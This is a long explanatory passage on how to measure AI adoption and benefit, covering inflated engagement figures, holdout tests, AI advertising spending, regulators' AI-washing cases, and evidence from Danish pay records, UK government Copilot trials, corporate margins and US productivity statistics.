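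Free offers reach people who would not pay, or would not pay yet. In July 2025 the Indian telephone company Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search service. In November OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, to people in India who signed up during a promotion. Subscriber counts taken during such a year combine people who would pay $20 a month with people who claimed the offer but place no value on the product.

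Unlike a temporary offer, a permanent free plan never requires users to decide whether to pay. OpenAI reports that its weekly users have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, Asia and less developed countries, and mentions its free and low-cost plans in connection with this growth, though growth is naturally faster from a low base. People who return every week to a free chatbot evidently think it worth their time, but their use does not show what they would pay, or how many would stay if the free plan ended.

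### Bought and automated engagement

Some engagement comes from paid people or automated accounts. On GitHub, a website where programmers publish their work, users can give a project a star with one click, and investors and developers often treat a high star count as a sign of demand. In *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), He, Yang and colleagues searched the site's public records for accounts that gave a star and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects within a short time. Most of the suspicious stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malicious software. Most of the rest promoted projects in a few fields, including AI and blockchain.

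These stars are only suspected fakes, because a newcomer who joins GitHub to star one project and then leaves looks the same as a bought account. He et al. also found that fake stars attracted real ones for only about two months and then held a project back. Buying stars amounts to buying the first few adopters in an information cascade, and here the cascade seems to end once developers try the software.

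Paid endorsements work in a similar way if buyers don't know about the payment. American advertising rules require endorsers to disclose payment from the seller. In September 2025 ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, published a price list for promotional posts by more than 200 influencers on the social network X. ZachXBT said that more than 160 accounts had accepted the deal and that fewer than five had labelled their posts as advertising. Nobody has audited these claims, and the list concerned cryptocurrency in general, but the same kind of accounts promote AI-themed assets.

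Crypto tokens are tradable digital assets, unrelated to the units of text that AI companies also call tokens. Some promoters have presented them as AI agents, or as a share in an agent's success. In October 2024 an anonymous creator launched a token called GOAT, and Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot with an account on X, began to promote it. The token's market value passed $1 billion within weeks and later fell by more than 90 percent. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so if a billion tokens exist and one sells for a dollar, the market value is a billion dollars. It can reach that level without anyone using an agent.

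People can also use a real agent's fame to promote a token without the developer's agreement. In January 2026, strangers launched a token named after Clawdbot, an open-source agent that had suddenly become popular. The token's value reached about $16 million before the agent's developer, Peter Steinberger, denied any connection to it and the price collapsed. Clawdbot, now called OpenClaw, was a real success with programmers, and only the investment was spurious.

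Counts of agents can also mislead because one person can create thousands. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in the same month, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found an unprotected database that linked them to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a simple script.

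Music streaming has some of the best figures on automated engagement, because services that pay royalties have a reason to detect it. The French service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent, typically generated by software that plays tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. If 2 percent of all streams go to AI tracks and 85 percent of those are fraudulent, people listening to AI music account for 0.3 percent of all streams (0.02 × 0.15).

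AI tracks make up about half of uploads to Deezer, but real listening to them accounts for only a few streams in every thousand. Uploads measure how cheap it is to make a track. The low share of streams doesn't cleanly measure listeners' taste, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. The figures also exclude songs that musicians made partly with AI.

### A holdout test

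A company that gives away its product can withhold the offer from a random group of people to find out how much use the offer caused. Marketers call this a *holdout test*. The following numbers are invented.

A company offers 100,000 people three months of a paid AI assistant for free. During the offer, 40,000 of them use the assistant, and three months after the offer ends, 12,000 still do. The company makes no offer to a holdout group chosen at random from the same population, and 8 percent of that group use the assistant at the later date.

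| Group among the 100,000 | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Would have used it at the later date anyway | 8% of 100,000 | 8,000 |
| Won over by the offer | 12,000 − 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Used it only while it was free | 40,000 − 12,000 | 28,000 |

Without the holdout group, the company could truthfully announce that 40,000 people had adopted the product, or that 30 percent of them had stayed. Neither figure would show that two-thirds of those who stayed would have come without the offer. Suppose the free period cost the company $15 for each person who used it, or $600,000 in all. That is $50 for each of the 12,000 customers who stayed, but $150 for each of the 4,000 whom the offer won over.

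The table assumes that everyone using the assistant at the later date had also used it during the offer. The 4,000 is a net figure. The offer might have won over 5,000 people and put off 1,000 who would have discovered the product later but had a bad first experience. The comparison also assumes that the offer doesn't affect the holdout group. If people who received the offer tell friends in that group about the assistant and some of them sign up, the 8 percent is too high and the effect of the offer looks smaller than it was.

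The estimate is also less certain when the holdout group is small. With 10,000 people in the group, chance could easily move the result by about 560 either way, so the offer won over somewhere between 3,400 and 4,600 people. With 1,000, the range is 2,300 to 5,700.

### Why continued use is not proof of benefit

The 4,000 people who stayed because of the offer now pay for the assistant, which is stronger evidence that it helps them than if they had only tried it. But some may stay for other reasons. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people who had just used a chatbot chose it more often for tasks that it made slower. A subscription may renew because its owner has forgotten it. Someone who has stored three years of notes in an assistant may keep paying because moving them would take a weekend. Customers of a credence good, such as contract review, may never learn that it serves them badly.

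People may also keep using a tool for a benefit other than the one a company wants to measure. The programmers in METR's first trial who kept using Cursor may have liked that it took less effort, so their continued use is not evidence that they worked faster.

People who stop using a product may still have benefited from it. The 28,000 who stopped might include a tenant who used the assistant to contest an eviction, won, and no longer needed it. She may have gained more than any of the 12,000 who stayed. Similarly, demand for tax advice in Claude's logs fell sharply on April 16, the day after the deadline, but that does not mean the advice was useless.

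The company can use the same holdout group to measure benefit, if it records something that matters to its users. Suppose it asks both groups to log their paperwork time three months after the offer, and the group that got the offer averages two minutes a week less. Four percent of that group use the assistant because of the offer, so if the offer changes paperwork time only for these people, they save an average of 2 ÷ 0.04 = 50 minutes a week.

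Such a small average difference is very hard to detect. If the time people spend on paperwork typically varies by two hours a week, the margin of error with 100,000 people in one group and 10,000 in the other is about two and a half minutes, which is larger than the difference. To reduce the margin to one minute, the company would need about 110,000 people in each group. A better test would use a workplace where nearly everyone who receives the assistant uses it. The average difference would then be almost the full 50 minutes, and a few hundred people would be enough to detect it.

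## Advertising claims: how AI is promoted and what regulators and courts found

Usage records show what people do with AI after companies persuade them to try it. Much of that persuasion is advertising, and outsiders can estimate part of what companies spend on it. Regulators and courts have checked a few advertising claims against the evidence behind them.

### How much AI advertising there is

No reliable figure exists for total spending on AI promotion, either in the United States or worldwide. Tracking firms estimate parts of it by recording advertisements and working out what each probably cost. The firm iSpot does this for American linear television, meaning scheduled broadcast and cable channels. Marketing Brew (2026) published its estimates for five companies, in millions of dollars:

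| Company | All of 2025 | January 1 to April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 190.5 | 81.7 |
| Meta | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| OpenAI | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| Microsoft | 61.1 | 34.4 |
| Anthropic | 16.5 | 21.1 |
| Total | 399.3 | 266.3 |

The five companies spent two-thirds as much on advertising in the first 110 days of 2026 as in all of 2025. That pace may not have lasted, because the period included the Super Bowl, when a 30-second slot cost around $8 million. Marketing Brew specifies only for Google that the ads promoted AI products, so the totals for Meta and Microsoft may include other advertising.

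Online advertising is growing as well. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity spent an estimated $426 million on it in 2025, more than triple the 2024 figure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up*. A June report by Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks apps and digital advertising, covers digital ads from any company that promotes the AI in its products, such as a bank or a vitamin seller. Sensor Tower estimates that companies spent $1.3 billion on these ads from January to May 2026, up 48 percent from a year earlier, according to Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI*.

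These estimates depend heavily on what the trackers count. Briefly's *The Surprising Advertising Strategy AI Companies Are Investing in to Stand Out* cites another tracker, MediaRadar, which put Google's advertising for Gemini at nearly $17 million between October 2024 and October 2025. That is less than a tenth of iSpot's figure for Google's television ads alone in 2025. Gemini is only one of Google's AI products, which may explain much of the difference. AI advertising is also recent. Digiday reported MediaRadar estimates that spending on ads for AI products rose from $5.6 million in the first half of 2023 to more than $107 million in the first half of 2024.

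Company accounts show much larger sums, but these cover more than advertising. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, based on audited documents, that OpenAI's sales and marketing costs rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. Television ads made up about 1 percent of the 2025 figure. The rest could include salespeople, online ads and many other costs, which the published figures do not separate.

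The share of major broadcast advertising devoted to AI is also uncertain. MediaPost reports that 15 of the 66 ads in the 2026 Super Bowl, or 23 percent, featured AI. However, EMARKETER's *AI took center stage at Super Bowl LX* describes a mixture of ads for AI products and ads made with AI. More than a third of AI-related social media comments were about an ad with AI-generated characters for the coffee chain Dunkin'. EMARKETER's *AI services beat beer and auto brands in Super Bowl engagement* reports that seven AI platforms bought ads, up from one in 2025. If each ran one ad, their ads made up about a tenth of the total. There is no comparable figure for television advertising as a whole.

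It is hard to tell how much this advertising increases adoption. Half of the social media comments on the AI-related Super Bowl ads were sharply negative, yet AI services drew more engagement than any other category. Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and Claude's share of the American market for AI assistants rose from 5 percent in December to almost 14 percent in May. But OpenAI spent nine times as much as a year earlier, and ChatGPT's share fell below half in March. Anthropic also released better models in those months. It could isolate the effect of its ads with a holdout test that withholds them from randomly chosen cities.

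### What the law requires

*AI washing* means making false or exaggerated claims about whether a product or company uses AI, or about what its AI can do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues it under a general ban on deceptive business practices. A seller can break the law by making a claim that is false or misleading, or one that the seller lacks adequate evidence for at the time.

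A finding that a seller lacked evidence for a claim does not prove that the product fails to work. If a company advertises in January that its assistant cuts paperwork by 30 percent without ever having tested this, the claim is unlawful even if a trial in June finds a 35 percent cut, because the company had no evidence when it advertised.

Regulators first decide what message customers would take from an ad, including anything it implies, and then ask whether the seller's evidence supports that message. A test on student essays, for example, is poor evidence for a claim about marketing copy. British advertising rules are similar, and require advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them.

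### Features that were not yet available

In 2024 Apple promoted its new iPhones by advertising a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri. It later postponed the features indefinitely and withdrew the ads. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising, concluded that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now", according to CTV News. Buyers also brought a class action alleging that Apple had promoted abilities that did not exist.

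Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether its ads were deceptive. The settlement, which still needed a judge's approval, covered about 37 million devices and offered owners $25 to $95 per device, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment after Apple agrees*. Even at $25 each, $250 million covers only 10 million devices, so Apple could pay these amounts only if owners claimed for fewer than 30 percent of the eligible devices.

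The buyers said they would have paid much less for the phones, or not bought them, if they had known the features were missing. Their complaint cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which potential iPhone buyers looked forward to the improved Siri more than any other feature. In the experiment on smart televisions, by contrast, the words "artificial intelligence" made people less willing to buy. A specific promise about a familiar assistant may be more attractive than a general label. But the survey does not show how many people would have bought the phones without the improved Siri.

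### Accuracy and earnings

An iPhone owner can soon discover that a feature is missing, but an accuracy claim is much harder to check. The company Workado sold a tool that was supposed to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing with more than 98 percent accuracy. Someone who needs such a tool usually doesn't know who wrote the text, so they cannot tell when the tool is wrong.

The FTC alleged that Workado lacked competent and reliable evidence for the figure. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model's developers had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing accurately, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing material. In tests on non-academic AI-written text, the model was right about 53 percent of the time.

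Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado must now have evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well its detectors work, and must publish a description of that evidence within a day of making the claim. It also had to tell customers about the settlement, but the order does not require it to pay money. Timeliness matters for AI detectors because a test on text from a 2023 model may be weak evidence of how well they recognize text from a newer one.

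Other sellers promise that AI will make their customers money. Air AI sold small businesses coaching and a "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace customer-service staff. The FTC sued it in August 2025, alleging that it promised customers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days and did not honour its refund guarantees. Customers lost about $19 million.

The court order in the 2026 settlement set an $18 million judgment against Air AI and its owners, but the FTC suspended most of it because they could not pay. According to CFO Dive, they will pay $50,000, or about a quarter of a cent for every dollar their customers lost. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities. The size of a judgment can therefore be a poor guide to what customers recover and what false claims cost the seller.

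The company Growth Cave claimed that its AI software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. The FTC alleged that users had to upload their own ads, arrange their own appointments and type their own messages to customers. Users could discover this manual work only after paying. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) reports that a settlement bars the company from misrepresenting that AI will raise a product's profitability, effectiveness or efficiency.

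### AI that was not there

Some companies have claimed to use AI they did not have. When such claims mislead investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can bring a case, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Even if the company's customers were satisfied, these cases depend on whether it deceived investors about something that mattered to their decision. The FTC's case against CMG Media, a media and marketing company, instead concerned false claims to customers.

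| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | It used AI and its clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 penalty in March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, restaurant technology | Its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | SEC order in January 2025, no fine |
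| Nate, shopping app | Its AI completed purchases for users | Workers, mainly in the Philippines, completed them by hand | Prosecutors charged founder Albert Saniger with fraud in April 2025 |
| CMG Media | Its "Active Listening" AI picked out useful conversations from smart devices | It had no such tool and resold email lists at a markup | $930,000 from CMG and two partners, final in August 2026 |

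Delphia settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and the charges against Saniger are allegations.

Customers of Presto and Nate could have got what they wanted even if people did the work, since restaurants received their orders and shoppers received their purchases. Automation mattered more to investors, because software can handle a thousand more purchases at little extra cost, while a company that relies on people has to hire more of them. Nate's investors put in more than $40 million, believing that its costs would stay low as it grew, but prosecutors said that its true rate of automation was effectively zero.

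Small businesses bought CMG's service because they thought it would let them target ads using people's conversations. CMG told them that consumers had agreed to this. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected no voice data and obtained no consent. It announced the final orders on August 27 (FTC, 2026).

A company can also mislead people by leaving something out. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot's answers might be false. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings. Because the case was about whether users had enough information to decide how far to rely on the chatbot, the authority did not have to establish how often the chatbot's answers were wrong.

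### What users say and what a product does

The NAD's June 2025 review of Microsoft 365 Copilot directly addressed the difference between perceived value and measured benefit. The NAD reviewed Microsoft's claims as part of its routine monitoring of advertising. It can only recommend changes, but Fleischaker (2026) points out in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can refer to its decisions.

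The NAD accepted most of Microsoft's claims about what Copilot can do, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025). Customers would understand from the ads that Copilot could summarize and draft from their files without important limits on file type, size or number. Some limits existed, but the NAD decided they did not affect how people used the product.

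The National Advertising Division objected to Microsoft's description of Business Chat, a Copilot feature that answers questions using a company's files and the web. Microsoft said it worked "seamlessly" and "in the flow of work", although it could not create a document in another Microsoft program without manual steps. Because Microsoft called all these features Copilot, customers might not realize that Business Chat could do less than the Copilot inside Word. The division recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose such limits.

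Microsoft had also advertised that 67, 70 and 75 percent of users "say they are more productive" after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks. The figures came from its own study of Copilot in the workplace. The NAD found that the study showed that users felt more productive, which was not a good fit for an objective claim. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with some of the NAD's conclusions but agreed to follow its recommendations. The NAD did not judge certain other productivity claims because Microsoft permanently dropped them during the review.

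Microsoft's sentence was literally about what users said, and the NAD did not dispute that they had said it. But a customer who reads it on a product page will probably conclude that Copilot makes people more productive, which a survey of opinions cannot establish. AI slowed down the programmers in METR's first trial, yet a seller could have surveyed them and truthfully advertised that they felt faster.

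The rise from 67 to 75 percent could also mislead readers, depending on who answered each time. Suppose 100 people try a product and 67 of them say after six weeks that it makes them more productive. If 11 of the other 33 then stop using it and drop out of the survey, the same 67 make up 75 percent of the remaining 89. The percentage rises even though nobody has changed their mind. Microsoft could rule this out by reporting the answers of the same people at each date, including those who had stopped using Copilot.

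The National Advertising Division did not find that Copilot fails to raise productivity. Microsoft could support an objective productivity claim with a randomized trial that compares finished work, including any errors in it, with and without the tool. User opinions are still useful if an ad presents them as opinions. An office manager considering 200 licences might reasonably take them as a sign that staff will like Copilot, but would need other evidence to predict how many hours it will save.

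Fleischaker lists productivity claims based on user perceptions, like Microsoft's, among the recurring problems that the NAD has found in AI advertising. The list also includes ads for features that are not yet available and demonstrations that exaggerate performance.

### Claims to businesses and the Rytr reversal

In September 2024 the FTC announced several AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply, and it has continued to bring them under a new president and a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the CMG case in May 2026 as the thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. Fleischaker, a lawyer at another firm, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The two counts are probably based on different definitions, since some cases involve a false claim about AI and others an ordinary fraud that mentions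 it.

Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count concerned claims made to other businesses. The FTC has long protected business buyers, but this concentration is unusual. Many of the buyers were small firms, which may have no one able to test an AI product before paying for it. The same evidence rules apply to claims made to large companies with their own technical staff.

The FTC has also charged companies that supply misleading marketing to other sellers. In the CMG case, it alleged that the two smaller firms gave CMG marketing material that deceived CMG's customers. The legal theory behind such charges, called *means and instrumentalities*, was central to the agency's most notable retreat.

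Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused it of giving its users the means to deceive people, and of unfairly offering a tool that could produce large numbers of reviews regardless of their accuracy. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

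The FTC explains in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that a company can be liable for supplying the means to deceive if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The FTC concluded that none of these applied to Rytr. The tool had honest uses, such as giving a customer a first draft to edit, and the 2024 complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with it.

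The complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, which is hard to explain as honest customers describing their own purchases. The FTC answered that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that people were using these reviews unlawfully. On unfairness, it found that the complaint did not adequately allege substantial harm to consumers, or that any harm outweighed the tool's benefits. Ferguson had argued in 2024 that the complaint's reasoning would also condemn makers of pencils and word processors.

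The order also cites President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy, the reversal was the agency's first action under the plan. The commission's majority had changed since 2024, though the facts of the case had not. Ferguson had voted against the original settlement, and Rytr agreed to the reversal.

The reversal leaves the rules on advertising claims intact, because the case concerned what Rytr's customers might do with its product. In the same order, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. But the decision may make fake reviews easier to produce. If buyers don't suspect that reviews are fake, a few favourable ones could start an information cascade, as paid adoptions can.

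### How common are false claims?

These cases show what kinds of false claims companies make about AI, but not how common such claims are, because regulators choose which cases to bring. Ferguson said in December 2025 that the FTC had "not infrequently" found AI companies' claims to be "wildly inaccurate", but his impression comes from companies the agency had reason to examine.

The selection of cases probably favours some kinds of claim over others. Regulators hear from people who lose money or find a promised feature missing, but a customer who trusts an inaccurate contract-checking tool may never learn of its mistakes and so never complain. Claims about credence goods, which buyers are least able to check, may therefore be underrepresented.

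Most of the cases also ended in settlements, in which a company may accept an order without admitting the allegations or testing them in court. NAD decisions are more informative in one respect, because the NAD also publishes those that favour the advertiser. In June 2025, for example, it found evidence for Samsung's claim to make the "smartest" fridge (BBB National Programs, *Monthly Case Report*, 2025). But the NAD reviews claims that it chooses or that competitors complain about, so its decisions cannot show what share of AI advertising claims are unsupported either.

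According to Sensor Tower, more than 200,000 apps promote AI features in their descriptions. Comparing that number with 13 FTC cases would not show how common false claims are, because nobody has checked the other apps. A researcher could estimate the rate by choosing 300 of the apps at random and testing one specific claim from each. If 60 claims were false, the estimated rate among all such apps would be about 20 percent, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. To learn how many sellers had evidence for their claims, a regulator would need to ask all 300 companies for it.

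## Company accounts and national statistics: where gains show up and where they do not

Pay records, company accounts and national statistics track earnings, hours, sales and profits regardless of what people believe about AI. If AI saves a lot of time, some of the benefit should eventually appear in them. Little has so far, although each source would miss some kinds of gain.

### Danish pay records

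Researchers in Denmark can link workers' survey answers to official records of their monthly pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed people in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024. Each round produced about 25,000 complete responses, and the workers came from about 7,000 workplaces.

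Users said chatbots saved them an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Randomized trials in some of the same occupations have often found gains of more than 15 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard say the difference arises because the trials concentrated on the occupations where AI helps most, and because many ordinary workers lack the training and support that people in an experiment get.

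To see whether any of this reached workers' pay, the researchers compared how the earnings of users and non-users changed after ChatGPT came out, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Comparing pay at a single date would have been misleading, because chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users but had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Suppose a user earned 42,000 kroner a month in November 2022 and a non-user earned 40,000, and both got 5 percent raises over the next two years. The user now earns 2,100 kroner more, but the chatbot added nothing, because both got the same percentage raise.

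Using pay records up to June 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent. The newest version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), extends the records to December 2024 and rules out effects above 2 percent. It found no effect among people who used chatbots every day, or among those who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although the estimates for single occupations are imprecise. Most users (97.7 percent) also said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

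The 2025 version estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. At 5 percent, a time saving of 2.8 percent would raise pay by 0.14 percent, or 700 kroner on a salary of 500,000, which is too small for a study of this size to detect. The study would have detected a raise of the full 2.8 percent.

The null result on pay is therefore weak evidence about output. Denmark's records of company finances were available only up to 2022, so the researchers could not check whether employers sold or earned more. The method would also miss any effect that users and non-users shared. If chatbots had cut the pay of every journalist by 3 percent, the difference between the two groups would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard think such an effect unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20 percent.

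People's tasks did change. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks. Around 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26 percent were fitting AI into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use.

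Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who did so grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help newcomers do work they could not have done before. But people often change jobs because the new one pays more, so a fairer comparison would be with people who changed occupation without using chatbots.

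The study also tests whether AI adoption explains the recent fall in jobs for young workers. In several of the 11 occupations, the share of early-career workers has declined in Denmark, as it has in the United States, but it declined no faster at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The researchers calculate that AI adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a decline of about 0.6 points. The investment bank Goldman Sachs now finds that American industries where more firms use AI have slower employment growth, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. This is a correlation, and slow-growing industries may differ in other ways. The Goldman finding is also nearly two years newer than the Danish data, which describe the chatbots of 2024 and cannot show how agents that finish a day's work have affected pay or hiring.

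### Office assistants in the British government

Several British government departments tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024 and early 2025. Most of the published savings are civil servants' own estimates, but one department also timed some of the work.

The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) corrects these answers, which few surveys do. If someone did not use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

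The evaluators then watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Quality with and without (out of 5) | Saving per task in the diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 and 3 | 48 min |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.7 and 3.5 | 12 min |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1 and 2 | none |
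| Analyzing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 | 36 min |

In both the diaries and the timed tasks, Copilot helped most with summaries, where it was both faster and better. People believed it had shortened data analysis by more than half an hour, but in the timed tasks the Copilot group took longer and produced worse analysis. Slides took less time with Copilot but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without it. The department concluded that bias in the diaries had only a small effect on its findings. Eleven people are too few to confirm or refute that, because one skilled Excel user in the smaller group could have produced the difference between the groups.

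The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, though it had not collected much data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. Still, 72 percent of the people who returned diaries were satisfied with the tool.

The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes a larger trial of 20,000 employees in 12 organizations, each of which committed to at least 1,000 licences. Participants reported saving 26 minutes a day. Microsoft promotes this on its website as nearly two weeks a year, and adds that nine of the 12 organizations chose to keep their licences. The trial had no comparison group, so the 26-minute figure is based entirely on participants' guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken.

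The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improves on this by also surveying staff without a licence. It compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users and adjusted for their grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. Users saved an estimated 19 minutes a day on average across eight routine tasks, about a quarter less than the cross-government figure. The department gave out licences first-come, first-served and took no measurements beforehand, so some of the estimated saving may reflect differences in the people who asked for a licence early rather than the effect of Copilot.

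All of the department's figures are self-reported. Its staff estimated that they saved 25 minutes a day on writing emails. In the timed sessions at the Department for Business and Trade, Copilot saved 13 seconds on the email task, so staff would need to do about 115 such tasks a day to save 25 minutes. The emails written with Copilot were better, and real emails may be harder to write than the test one, but it is hard to see how both figures could be right.

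### "Zero financial payoff"

In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Slok split the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into the seven biggest technology companies, known as the Magnificent Seven, and the other 493. Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins were rising for the seven and flat for the rest. According to Fortune (2026), profit margins at the seven rose from around 15 to 25 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the others stayed at about 10 percent.

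The rise in profits at the seven companies is poor evidence that using AI pays. Several of them sell AI or the chips and data centers that run it, so part of their profits comes from other companies' spending on AI and would rise even if the buyers wasted the money.

Flat margins at the other 493 companies don't show that AI failed there either. A firm with $100 million in sales and $90 million in costs has a margin of 10 percent. Suppose AI cuts its costs by 2 percent, to $88.2 million. If its rivals make the same saving and competition pushes prices down by 2 percent, sales fall to $98 million and profit to $9.8 million. The margin is still 10 percent, because customers have received the whole gain. Flat revenue per worker is harder to explain this way, because it should rise in any firm that serves more customers with the same staff.

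An average over 493 companies can also hide gains at some of them. If AI raised the margin from 10 to 11 percent at a fifth of the companies, and all were of similar size, the average would rise only to 10.2 percent, a change that would be hard to notice. Other forces move margins much more than that. Slok (2026) points out in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that margins in health care have halved since 2015, a decline that began long before ChatGPT. Slok did not compare companies that use AI heavily with those that hardly use it, which would be needed to tell whether AI raised or lowered margins.

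Studies find some gains among firms that invest in particular ways, such as those that bought AI to reach or serve customers in the survey of finance chiefs, or those that combined computers with decentralized decision-making. But strong firms are also quicker to invest. In Denmark, firms that encouraged chatbot use were already more productive than others in the same industry, so a simple comparison of heavy investors with other firms includes an advantage that did not come from AI.

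The economists at the two firms disagree mostly about the future. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy. Slok told clients that mainstream companies are cutting back and starting to treat token spending as a cost. He doubts that they can turn cheap intelligence into higher margins, because intelligence in business "is mostly judgment". The October figures fit both views, since they would look the same whether the gains were delayed or never coming. But they make it unlikely that most large companies have already had big gains and kept them as profit.

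### The national productivity figure

American businesses outside farming produced 2.4 percent more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. The bureau's November figure, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower because it was based on less complete output data.

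That revision was larger than the 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year that British executives' estimates imply for AI. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped raise measured average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

Even a perfectly accurate productivity figure could not prove or refute an effect of AI, because no one can observe how the American economy would have grown without it. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so growth of 2.4 percent is ordinary. It could reflect a 2.1 percent trend with a small boost from AI, a 2.4 percent trend with no boost, or a weak year in which growth would have been 1.5 percent without AI. Growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.3 percent, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, but that period began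 three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic.

AI can also raise measured national productivity without helping the people who use it. Companies that sell chips, software and computing power produce a great deal per worker, so when they grow faster than everyone else, the national average goes up. According to the bureau, productivity over the same year rose by 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing. The corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent. Nonfinancial corporations include the technology giants, which may be why their results look so much better than those of Slok's 493 companies.

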